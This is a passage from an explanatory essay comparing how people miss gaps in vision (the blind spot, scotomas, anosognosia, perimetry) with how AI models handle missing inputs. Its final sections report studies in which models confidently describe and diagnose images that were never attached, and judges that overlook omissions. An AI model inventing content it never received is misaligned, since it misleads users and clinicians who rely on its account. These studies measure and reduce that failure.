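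1. Each level-1 module turns its current activities, r, into a predicted image, Ur. The columns of the matrix U are the patterns that the module has learned, and each activity sets the strength of one pattern.
2. The module subtracts this prediction from its actual input, x, which leaves the error x − Ur.
3. Level 2 sends down its own prediction, h, of what the module's activities should be.
4. The module changes its activities at the rate

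dr/dt = a Uᵀ(x − Ur) + b(h − r) − c g′(r)

The term with a moves the activities towards values that reproduce the input, and the term with b moves them towards what level 2 predicts. The last term pulls them towards zero, so that only a few neurons are strongly active at a time. The constants a, b and c weight these terms, and in the simulation they were 1/3, 1/10 and 1/2.

After training, Raman and Sarkar created a blind spot by setting to zero the connections that carry errors from the central 8 × 8 pixels. In the equation, this replaces Uᵀ(x − Ur) with

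UᵀM(x − Ur)

where M multiplies the errors from those pixels by 0 and all other errors by 1. The network still makes a prediction for the missing pixels, but no error from them can correct it.

A network with one neuron shows the effect. The neuron's pattern is a bar across two pixels, so an activity of r predicts a brightness of r in both. The real image has a brightness of 1 in the left pixel and 0 in the right. Leaving out the terms with b and c, the activity changes in proportion to (1 − r) + (0 − r), or 1 − 2r, and settles at 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in each pixel. Cutting the connection from the right pixel leaves only 1 − r, so the activity settles at 1. The network then predicts a complete bar and has no error left, although the image contains only the left half of the bar.

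The full network is more selective, because many patterns compete to explain the image. When a bar ended inside the blind spot, the activities stayed low and the network did not extend the bar. When the bar extended past the far side, they jumped almost to the level of a network without a blind spot. The response to a bar on both sides was well above the sum of the responses to each side alone, as in the monkeys. Two bars that did not line up joined only if the misalignment was small, which matches what people see. Long straight bars are more common in natural scenes than bars with a jog in them.

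Raman and Sarkar created the blind spot in their model only after training because the corresponding neurons in V1 normally receive input from the other eye. These neurons can learn the usual patterns from that input and then apply them when the signal is missing.

This mechanism may also explain the preference for the disc in the blind spot. Signals from real stripes contain noise, so they never match a prediction exactly. The filled-in stripes produce no errors, so they can seem to fit the prediction better. Ehinger and colleagues suggest this explanation but call it speculative. They also considered whether the retina around the blind spot sends unusually strong signals, but this is less likely because the matching region of the other eye is also unusually sensitive.

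The model also shows why a missing signal is hard to recognise from the inside. Level 2 receives an error of zero both when the prediction is perfect and when the connection is gone. A separate process that tracked the errors over many images could detect this blind spot, since a working connection would rarely carry zero error for long, but the network has no such process.

The model is limited as an account of the brain. It deals only with bars, and its units are pixels, so Raman and Sarkar could compare it with experiments only in general terms. It also predicts extra activity in V1 during filling-in, which electrode recordings have shown in monkeys but imaging has not shown in humans.

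### Gaps that do send a signal

If filling-in depends on the lack of a contradicting signal, it should be weaker across a gap that falls on working receptors. Ramachandran and Gregory created such gaps in 1991 by placing a patch on a background of twinkling dots, away from the viewer's line of sight. When people kept their eyes still, the patch faded after a while and the twinkling seemed to cover it. Researchers call the faded region an artificial scotoma.

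The brain is active during this kind of fading. In *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007) found that when the texture around such a patch suddenly disappears, people see a phantom texture inside the patch, where there had been none. The effect carried over from one eye to the other, so it must arise in the cortex, not the retina.

Unlike the optical blind spot, which fills in at once, an artificial scotoma can take several seconds to fill in, and eye movements make the patch visible again. The receptors keep sending a signal about the patch, but it is ignored, like the signal from the nose. People see their noses when they attend to them, whereas Weil and Rees report that attending to the patch makes it more likely to disappear. Looking for an existing signal therefore does not always make it available.

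Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, compared the two kinds of gap directly, using gaps of the same size in the same part of the visual field. They analysed results from 59 people, who saw two upright bars of moving stripes one after the other and said which had more stripes. One bar was always complete, with 0.3 stripes per degree. The other could be complete, pass through the blind spot, have a grey patch over its middle or have its middle erased. People who fill in stripes that are not there will overestimate the number, so the method does not require anyone to say whether they see a gap.

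The measure is the stripe density at which a bar with a gap seems to have as many stripes as the complete bar. Each bar had 10° of visible stripes, and the average gap was about 6.2° high. A person who counted only the visible stripes would need about 0.49 stripes per degree (0.3 × 16.2 / 10), while a person who filled in the gap completely would need 0.30. In the larger of two groups, the median density was 0.33 for the blind spot, 0.37 to 0.38 for the erased gaps and 0.39 for the grey patch. On a scale where 0.49 means no filling-in and 0.30 means complete filling-in, these medians correspond to about 83% at the blind spot, about 60% across the erased gaps and a little over 50% behind the patch.

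The real difference may be larger, because Revina and Maus left out results they could not measure reliably, including those of people who seemed never to fill in the gap. In the larger group, this left 31 of 37 people for the blind spot but only 24 for the grey patch. These exclusions probably made filling-in behind the patch look stronger than it was.

Their explanation is that receptors facing an artificial gap signal a plain surface, which competes with the prediction of more stripes. A grey patch competes most because it stands out most. The optic disc sends no signal, and this absence is not evidence of a gap. Small eye movements could also have weakened filling-in across the artificial gaps, which, unlike the blind spot, do not move with the eye. Revina and Maus think eye movements can't be the whole explanation because the stripes were moving and appeared for only 0.8 seconds.

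Reaction times are not a consistent sign of the gap. The people counting stripes were slowest when the bar passed through the blind spot. Across the experiments with striped discs, people were about 10 milliseconds faster when they chose the disc in the blind spot, but only the first experiment showed a clear difference on its own.

Colour, texture and moving patterns can all fill in at the blind spot, and researchers are still working out which other features do. Wang, He and Chung (2025) mapped the right eye's blind spot in seven people to test whether the speed of motion also fills in (*Perceptual Filling-in of Motion Speed at the Physiological Blind Spot*).

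Input from one eye can affect what people see near the other eye's blind spot, even when that input is blank. Revina and Maus describe an experiment in which people wore a patch over one eye while shapes appeared near the blind spot of the other. The shapes seemed to stretch towards the centre of the blind spot. When the experimenters removed the patch and showed that eye a uniform screen, the shapes did not seem to stretch, although the screen contained no information about them.

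## Patients' reports and visual field tests

Doctors call any blind or weakened region of the visual field a *scotoma*. The optical blind spot is a natural scotoma, and disease can create others where a person used to see normally. Many people with scotomas from disease do not notice them, even when they are much larger than the optical blind spot. Doctors can still map these scotomas from the same people's reports if they ask whether the person sees a light rather than whether there is a gap.

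### What people with scotomas see

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often affecting side vision first. Health websites tend to illustrate it with a scene viewed through a black tunnel or covered in black patches. In *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013) tested whether patients see this. They showed 50 patients six versions of an outdoor scene and asked which was closest to their own experience. All the patients had scotomas in both eyes but still had sharp central vision.

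| Version of the scene | Patients who chose it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13 |
| Blurred patches | 27 |
| Missing patches, with the surroundings continued across them | 8 |
| Tunnel with blurred edges | 2 |
| Tunnel with black edges | 0 |
| Black patches | 0 |

The 13 who chose the unaltered scene were completely unaware of their loss. When the patients described their sight in their own words, ten used "missing" and six "blur", but only one used "black" and nobody used "tunnel".

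The patients had to choose from pictures the researchers had made, and they looked at those pictures through their own scotomas. They all knew they had glaucoma, so the study left out people with undiagnosed glaucoma, who are presumably less likely to have noticed anything. On the other hand, one eye can make up for a loss in the other, so some of the 13 may have had little missing from their combined view.

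Fletcher, Schuchard and Walker, in *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central Scotomas In AMD*, avoided this last problem by testing 153 patients with both eyes open. All had age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages the centre of the retina. Before testing, the researchers asked the patients whether they could see blind spots, and whether anything had led them to believe they had some. They then flashed spots of laser light on white paper and found blind spots (scotomas) near the centre of gaze in 134 of them.

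Of these, 75 (56%) were completely unaware of their scotomas, some of which were as wide as 30°. They knew that their sight was bad but not that part of it was missing. People usually notice their noses when asked about them directly, but direct questions did not help these patients find their scotomas.

The other 59 had noticed things disappearing, most often letters while they were reading. One patient was trying to step on a cockroach when it ran into the scotoma, and had to wait for it to reappear. Only two of the 134 had seen the scotoma itself. One woke to see a dark spot on the ceiling that vanished as soon as the patient got up. The other saw a dark area on the way to the bathroom at night, until the light went on.

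Patients with larger scotomas were no more likely to be aware of them. Those who had some awareness made fewer reading errors, 3.3 in every 16 items compared with 5.4 for unaware patients. Knowing about a scotoma may help people read around it, but people who read well may also be more likely to notice when a letter vanishes.

### Losing a signal that once arrived

Dennett argued that people don't notice the blind spot because the visual system never received input from it and so never came to demand any. The patients with AMD had received input from the centre of the retina for decades. If that were enough to create a lasting demand, they should have noticed when the input stopped, but most did not. A gap can therefore go unnoticed even where a signal used to arrive.

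*The Invisibility of Scotomas I* (Peli, Goldstein and Jung, 2023) points out that when people with a scotoma in one eye cover their healthy eye, the scotoma is invisible immediately. Similarly, when a person with normal vision closes one eye, the cortex suddenly loses the signals it has always received for the open eye's blind spot, but the person sees no hole. These cases count against a reply Dennett could make, that AMD and glaucoma usually develop slowly enough for the brain to stop expecting the signal.

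A stroke can also cut off part of the visual field suddenly. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* reviews three studies of how many patients were unaware of such a loss, with figures of 62%, 19% and 16%. The 16% is the share of 479 patients who did not complain of field loss, which is not quite the same as being unaware of it. *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke* found that most patients knew about their loss. Sudden losses may be easier to notice than slow ones, but stroke patients may also know about their loss because doctors examine them and tell them what they have lost.

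These findings count against Dennett's explanation of why no process in the brain checks for the missing signal, but not against the more general claim that a gap goes unnoticed unless some process compares the input received with the input expected. The patients with AMD who noticed something were expecting to see a particular letter or insect, rather than expecting input from a particular part of the eye.

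Peli and colleagues also propose an alternative to filling-in, which they call carving, in which the brain leaves out the missing region and pulls its edges together. They simulated this with an image-editing algorithm that traces paths of inconspicuous pixels across a picture, forces the paths through the scotoma, and deletes them one by one until nothing inside the scotoma remains. The edited picture has no hole, but objects near the scotoma shrink. Two patients with small scotomas from brain damage had reported this kind of distortion, in which one of a person's shoulders looked thinner than the other.

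Carving does not fit the stripe-counting experiment at the optical blind spot, where people's answers included most of the stripes that would have been in the gap. However, Peli and colleagues apply their hypothesis only to damage beyond the receptors, and the optic disc has no receptors. If they are right, such damage makes objects look distorted. A patient could detect the damage from this distortion only by comparing a distorted object with an undistorted one, such as one shoulder with the other.

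### Anosognosia and Anton syndrome

Doctors see anosognosia, unawareness of one's own impairment, most often after a stroke in the right half of the brain that paralyses the left side of the body. A patient asked to raise the left arm may insist that it has moved when it has not. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes patients who claim to have just walked to the bathroom. Others admit that they are paralysed but still try to stand up. Some deny the paralysis but behave as if they knew about it, so information about the paralysis affects what they do but not what they say.

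The condition usually passes. Besharati and colleagues cite a study of 58 patients with damage to the right half of the brain. After three days, 38% were unaware of their paralysis, and this fell to 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Some of this improvement may not be real, because patients who hear the same questions repeatedly can learn the expected answer.

Doctors can also cause temporary anosognosia when they inject a drug that shuts down one half of the brain before epilepsy surgery. Meador, Loring and colleagues, in *Anosognosia and asomatognosia during intracarotid amobarbital inactivation*, studied 62 such patients. While the half that does not control language was inactive, 88% were unaware that one side of their body was paralysed. Nobody had selected these patients for denying a disability, and the paralysis was certainly real. But the drug may also have shut down whatever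 normally monitors movement, so the result does not show that people overlook sudden paralysis when the rest of the brain is working.

In Anton syndrome, people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, usually on both sides of the brain, deny that they are blind. *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a partial case in a 69-year-old man who lost the upper half of his visual field after a stroke and insisted that his sight was fine. He never responded deliberately to anything shown in the upper half, but he reacted faster to a target in the lower half if an identical one had appeared above it.

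Some information about objects in the blind area therefore still affected his responses, but nothing in the experiment suggests he had any information that the area was blind. Carota and colleagues raise the possibility that people need this leftover processing to deny blindness. A single patient can show that the processing and denial occur together, but not that denial depends on the processing.

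### Watching oneself on video

In 2009, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and three colleagues filmed a recent stroke patient with severe anosognosia and played the video back, so the patient could see the paralysis from the outside and after the event. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) describes the recovery of awareness as instant and permanent.

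Besharati, Moro and colleagues (2015), in *Another perspective on anosognosia*, adapted the method for two more patients. One had recently had a stroke and watched videos over several sessions, first of the arm and then of the leg. The other, whose stroke was long past, had one session, which included video of someone else. Both immediately became much more aware, and the videos seemed to start an eventual recovery, but the improvement did not automatically extend to every ability. The abstract does not give the length of follow-up.

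In *Knowing and not knowing*, Allum, Whittaker and Green report on a fourth patient, a man in his fifties who took part in several video sessions after a large brain haemorrhage. The effect was just as dramatic at first, but later he again denied that he was paralysed.

It is hard to tell from these cases how long the effect of video lasts. In the study of 58 patients, about seven in eight of those who were unaware after three days had apparently recovered by six months, so a recent stroke patient who remains aware after watching a video might have recovered anyway. The immediate change is better evidence, especially in the patient whose stroke was long past, because natural recovery was unlikely to happen during the session. But both patients in the 2015 study also received emotional support, which may have contributed.

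Four patients are also too few to estimate how often video works. All four improved at first, but a treatment that worked only 47% of the time would help every patient in about one of every 20 groups of four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Doctors are more likely to publish a striking recovery than a failure. Kim and colleagues found only nine treatment studies of any kind from 2006 onwards, covering 24 patients.

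Even if video does work, a patient who accepts the paralysis after watching one is not necessarily introspecting. The video provides the same evidence that a stranger would have, so the patient learns of the paralysis from an external source.

### How perimetry maps a scotoma

Perimetry is the standard way to map the visual field. A common version on the Humphrey Field Analyzer works as follows:

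1. The patient covers one eye, looks at a mark in the centre of a white bowl and holds a button.
2. The machine finds the approximate position of the eye's blind spot.
3. It flashes a small light for a fifth of a second at one of 54 places, in an unpredictable order. The patient presses the button on seeing a light.
4. If the patient presses, the machine later tries a dimmer light at that place. If not, it tries a brighter one. It continues until it can estimate the dimmest light that the patient would see about half the time.
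5. It compares the result at each place with the normal value for the patient's age and prints a map.

The machine gives sensitivity in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten in brightness. The sensitivity of Crabb and colleagues' patients averaged 8.7 dB below normal in the right eye, so they needed lights about seven times as bright as people with normal sight need (10^0.87 ≈ 7.4).

The map is reliable only if patients press the button when they see a light and not otherwise. Catch trials test this. In false-positive trials, the machine pauses as if to show a light but shows nothing, so any press is an error. Newer programs often estimate false positives from presses that come too soon to be a response to a light. In false-negative trials, the machine shows a bright light where the patient has already seen a much dimmer one. A miss suggests that the patient's attention has lapsed,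 although responses also become less consistent in damaged parts of the field.

False positives can hide a scotoma. If a patient really sees a fraction s of the lights at some place, and presses the button for a fraction g of those they do not see, the fraction of lights they report is

p = s + (1 − s)g

With g = 0.2, a patient who sees none of the lights still reports 20% of them, and a patient who reports 50% sees only 37.5%.

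The patient must also keep looking at the central mark, or the lights will fall on the wrong parts of the retina. *Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks* describes a man who was unaware that he had lost half his visual field. In a test that did not check his gaze, he could read the smallest letters on both sides, probably because he kept moving his eyes.

The Heijl-Krakau method uses the optical blind spot to check where the eye is looking. The machine occasionally shows a light where the blind spot should be. A patient who is looking at the fixation mark cannot see this light, so pressing the button suggests that the eye has moved. Patients do not need to know that they have a blind spot. Crabb and colleagues accepted a test only if the patient reported fewer than 25% of these lights and had a false-positive rate below 15%.

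This check is not perfect. The light is about 0.4° wide and the blind spot about 6°, so the eye can drift sideways by nearly 3° before the light becomes visible. If the machine has the wrong location for the blind spot, it may count an error when a patient looks steadily at the mark and honestly reports seeing the light. Someone who never presses the button will pass both this check and the one for false positives. For patients who have lost central vision and cannot look straight at a mark, researchers can use an eye tracker instead, as *Mapping the binocular scotoma in macular degeneration* did with nine people.

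### Why the same patient gives two answers

A patient can say "I see everything" and then miss every light in one part of the visual field, and can be sincere both times. The statement is a self-report about the whole field, while each press or missed press of the button is a report about the world, which the machine can compare with its record of where the light was.

That record is essential. Suppose a person is blind in one quarter of the visual field, and each quarter is equally likely. The machine picks a quarter at random and shows a light there, and the person reports it unless it falls in the blind quarter. The chance of a "no" is one in four whichever quarter is blind, so the answer alone says nothing about where the gap is. Let G be the blind quarter, R the answer and L the location of the light. Then

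I(G;R) = 0

I(G;R|L) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits

Identifying the quarter takes 2 bits, and one answer gives someone with the record a good part of that information. The person who gave the answer learns nothing about the gap unless they also find out where the light was.

The record also makes it harder to fake a defect. In *Phenotypic Analysis of Intentionally Created Monocular Visual Field Defects*, people pretended to have lost part of one eye's field while a machine tested both eyes in random order. To imitate a loss on the nose side of the right eye, they should have ignored lights to the left of the mark in that eye. Administrative staff and trainees generally ignored lights to the right in both eyes, perhaps because they assumed the right eye sees the right half of the scene.

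Visual field tests can miss damage too. According to *Visual fields interpretation in glaucoma*, patients can lose up to 40% of the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye before tests can detect any change in the field.

### Making a scotoma visible

How much of a scotoma people notice depends on what they are looking at. Peli and colleagues cite patients with damage to the central retina who saw a gap in a printed grid of lines but none in natural scenes. Even on the grid, the gap they reported was much smaller than the scotoma measured by perimetry.

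Flickering noise, like the "snow" on an untuned television, can make scotomas much easier to see. In *Subjective perception of visual field defects using random noise-moving images*, Inoue, Koike and colleagues (2024) filled a screen with 2 mm squares that changed randomly between five shades of grey 60 times a second. Patients covered one eye, looked at a central mark and drew any shadows they saw. For 165 of 205 eyes with glaucoma (80.5%), they drew a shadow in a half of the visual field, upper or lower, where perimetry had also found damage. The rate was 68% for early glaucoma and over 90% for moderate and advanced glaucoma, but 85% for the most severe, perhaps because those patients had too little normal vision left for comparison. Only one of 35 healthy eyes produced a false alarm.

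Checking only whether the drawings and perimetry agree on the upper or lower half of the visual field is a lenient test. Still, none of the glaucoma patients drew shadows only in halves where perimetry had found no loss, which would be surprising if they were guessing. But some may have seen their own perimetry maps before and known where to look.

In this test, some people even see a shadow at the optical blind spot, although it sends no signal. Part of the brain must therefore detect a difference between the blind spot and its surroundings, and under these conditions the difference affects what people report. This goes against the idea that people can find their blind spot only by noticing that something has disappeared.

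An illusion can also reveal a scotoma. After people have looked at flickering noise for a while, an area that received no flicker may seem to twinkle when the noise stops. *Illusory Stimuli Can Be Used to Identify Retinal Blind Spots* used this effect to estimate the size of patients' scotomas in under three minutes, compared with about 20 minutes per eye for a form of perimetry. Two participants saw no twinkling, and the researchers could not find out why. Seeing none did not mean that their vision was intact, and the researchers knew of their scotomas only from another test.

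## How AI models respond to missing inputs and to faults they have noted

Perimetry works because the machine records where each light appeared. Researchers who test AI models have a similar record because they choose the input. They can leave out an image or delete a line of text, then check whether the model's response indicates that something is missing.

### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent AI models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. Their test, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, paintings and circuit diagrams. One question is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". A response counts as a *mirage* if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and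 the mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

All the leading models in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. When the researchers added a common kind of evaluation instruction, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The descriptions were very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read the number on a Texas licence plate.

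The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was a common answer, but diseases together were more common, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Each prompt also included a false statement that there was one attachment, which makes this test harsher than Phantom-0. Models pointed out missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but the false statement raised the mirage rate in both.

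### Was the absence available to the model?

Mirages can produce correct answers. Four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. The questions evidently contain many clues. A small model trained only on the text of chest X-ray questions beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

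The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The drop is surprising because the questions contained the same clues as before. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from obvious clues when it is guessing, but otherwise behaves as if it had an image and also uses subtler patterns in the questions.

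If the image's absence had already affected GPT-5.1 as much as the sentence announcing it, adding that sentence should have made little difference. So the absence probably did not have its full effect on the original answers, though the model may still have registered it to some degree. The new instruction also asked for a guess and a reason, which may have lowered accuracy by itself.

Comparing answer formats provides better evidence. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that removed the charts from questions about charts. Under strict instructions, such as to output only an integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time. Under looser instructions, it did so 54% of the time. So for roughly a third of the questions, the missing chart could affect the response, but only if the format allowed the model to mention it. OpenAI says the model prioritized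 following the instructions over declining to answer. The older GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer about 34% of the time in both formats, so this behaviour got worse from one version to the next.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a smaller open model, whose mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 89.9% when it was instructed to answer directly. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) measures mirages with a prompt that asks for an answer without explanation and, on multiple-choice questions, for only the letter of an option. A model that follows such a prompt cannot mention that the image is blank, so some of the mirages in these tests may occur because the model is following instructions.

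None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and the older rates may not apply to them. The most recent commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers gave these three and two open models 4,751 questions without the images. Averaged over the five models, about 61% of responses answered the question, 23% acknowledged that the image was missing and 16% were empty.

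Nearly all the empty responses came from GPT-5.5, which returned nothing for 79% of the questions when the images were missing and 38% when they were included. The missing image seems to have affected its output, but an empty response doesn't tell a user what is wrong. Judging by the figures, the other four models answered the question in 71% to 77% of their responses.

The five models declined to answer 49% of questions about text in photographs but almost none of the multiple-choice questions about microscope images. One reason may be that a list of options encourages models to pick one.

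### Why training favours an answer

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Each training example contains an image V, a question Q and an answer A, and training penalises the model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The best possible model that uses the image has an average penalty of H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given both the question and the image. The best model that ignores the image has a penalty of H(A|Q). The difference is

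H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

Ignoring the image raises a model's training loss by the amount of information the image adds beyond the question. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is yes in 95% of the training examples, and the image always shows the correct answer. Ignoring the image then raises the loss by only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally common. If the text alone predicts most answers, training puts little pressure on the model to use the image.

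Moreover, if every training example has a suitable image, the penalty never depends on what the model does without one. Nothing rewards it for declining. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

The sum runs over possible images v, and p(v | q) is how likely the training data make each one. This dependence on training data could also explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something notable. The formula is an assumption about what models do, and the researchers did not measure it directly.

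On this account, a mirage closely resembles filling-in. In Raman and Sarkar's network, the prediction for the blind spot persisted because no error signal arrived to correct it. In a mirage, the question takes the place of the surrounding pattern, and no image arrives to correct the answer. But a question limits what an image might show much less than the white paper around a 6° gap limits what lies inside it. Filling the gap with more white paper is therefore usually correct, whereas two models given the same question can describe different tissues, one kidney and the other heart muscle.

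A larger difference is that software can check whether an image is present. In many models, an image enters the language model as a series of tokens, the units in which it processes its input. Without an image, those tokens are missing, and a few lines of code could count the attachments before the model runs. At the optical blind spot, looking harder does not help, because the eye has no comparable record of what should have arrived. The model's input does contain evidence that the image is missing, but that evidence may not affect the answer. In this respect a mirage is more like Anton syndrome, because an observer can easily demonstrate what is missing.

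A model can correctly report a missing image without much introspection, since anyone who can see the input could make the same report. The report would still be useful to the person whose upload failed.

Training can connect this evidence to the answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained open models on the same questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The models learned to answer in the first case and decline in the others. Across ten models, the mirage rate on the black and wrong images fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. These rates are probably too high, because the automated judge found more mirages than human reviewers did. For the model that the researchers studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

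| Image supplied | Mirages before training | Mirages after training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The model also became more likely to decline when the image was the right one, from 2.6% of the time to 14.8%.

Learning to report one kind of gap did not automatically teach the model to report another. When the researchers trained it only on right images and black ones, it stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 91.6% of the wrong ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about a valid image left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%.

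Wrong images of the same kind as the intended one are the hardest to detect because the model can only compare the image with the question. If a hospital's software attaches another patient's chest X-ray, the image may fit the question perfectly. The input then contains no sign of the error that the model could use in its answer. This is closer to the optical blind spot than a missing image is.

### Probes for mirages

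A model may also ignore an image that it did receive. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. The response alone does not show whether a model used the image, so the researchers ran each question with and without it and labelled the response with the image as follows:

1. It was *mirage-like* if both runs gave the same answer in similar words. The measure of similarity was the cosine between the two responses' word counts, which had to exceed 0.7.
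2. It was *non-mirage-like* if the run without the image produced an explicit statement that the image was missing or necessary.
3. It was *ambiguous*, and left out, if the run without the image produced a mirage but the two responses differed in their answer or wording.

These labels are indirect evidence of how well a model uses images. A model might use an X-ray properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without one, and a model that declines to answer without an image may still use one poorly when it has it.

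The researchers rephrased each question four times to prevent the probes from merely learning which topics produce mirages. They looked for pairs of phrasings in which one gave a mirage-like response and the other did not, for the same image. They trained linear probes on these pairs and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the responses. Another probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. The table gives the accuracy of each, where guessing would score 50%. VQA-RAD contains questions about radiology images, and MedXpertQA contains expert-level medical questions.

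| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Words only | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probes detected some trace of the difference, but in two of the six comparisons they beat the words-only classifier by no more than three points. The difference probe did much better, but it had access to both runs, and the labels came from comparing those runs. A model answering a user has only one run, so the difference probe's result does not show that the same information is available to the model.

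Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text without using visual information. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text contains few clues to the answer. For Ovis, a VQA-RAD question lowered the probability of the correct answer on average, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" alone. On the other two benchmarks, the question raised it. The researchers infer that VQA-RAD mirages mostly come from false images, whereas the other benchmarks mix the two kinds, which makes their mirages harder for one probe to identify.

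This is a weak basis for the distinction, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways. When the researchers trained probes only on questions that seemed to need an image, accuracy did not improve. They call the distinction a hypothesis and leave others to test it by altering the activations. We cannot tell from the words alone how the system produced them, as in the dispute about filling-in.

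*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degrades medical images and uses probes to test whether activations distinguish when a model answers from when it outputs "I don't know". A probe could succeed at this by detecting the decision to answer, without detecting how poor the image is.

### Noticing deleted text

Text allows a more direct test of whether a model notices a gap, because the model can receive both the complete and incomplete versions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The models' score, F1, combines the share of listed items that were really missing with the share of missing items that the model listed.

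The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, with 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code. A simple program could have solved every task. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform. The comparison with insertions is more informative. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter to poems and asked three of the models to find them, all three scored about 99.5%.

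The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the operation by which these models combine information from different parts of the input. For each position, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a key, k, from every position it can draw on. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight it gives to position i is

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

An inserted line has keys, so the model can attend to it, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the edited copy. The model can still attend to the deleted line in the original, but then it has to establish that nothing in the copy corresponds to it.

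To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. The marker works like the entry "Anna: not coming" on Dennett's guest list. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because marking each gap would make the task easier for almost any reader.

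A model looking for omissions usually has no complete copy to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this situation by asking three Qwen2.5 models to correct lists of acceptable answers, after planting two wrong entries in some lists and removing two correct ones from others. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already complete. A reviewer that always assumes something is missing will find more real gaps, but its warnings will be less informative.

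The same difficulty affects AI models that check clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that when a panel verified possible faults in such notes, it upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses and 6.1% of the reported omissions. An omission, unlike a wrong dose, leaves no text for a checker to cite. An automated search for better instructions found a remedy, which was to have the judge list what a note should contain and then look for each item. The list makes gaps easier to notice, but it can't help with anything the judge fails to include.

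### Faults that never reach the report

A model can also record a problem and then leave it out of its report. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) describes such a case from a study of document review. Each of four long documents contained four contradictions between distant sections. In a contract, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo.

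In one condition, a single AI agent reviewed each document. In the other, five agents each reviewed different sections, and the system combined their work into one report. Nine of the ten model configurations found between 62% and 79% of the contradictions with one agent, but at most 26% with five. The tenth found few in either condition. Fukui later discovered that the section labels given to the agents did not match the documents. In a repeat with correct labels, using one model and two documents, the share of contradictions found still fell from 87.5% to 15%.

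Most of this loss occurred because contradictory clauses went to different agents, so neither agent saw both. Nobody told the agents that the review was divided, so each could finish its part without any sign that the wider comparison was missing.

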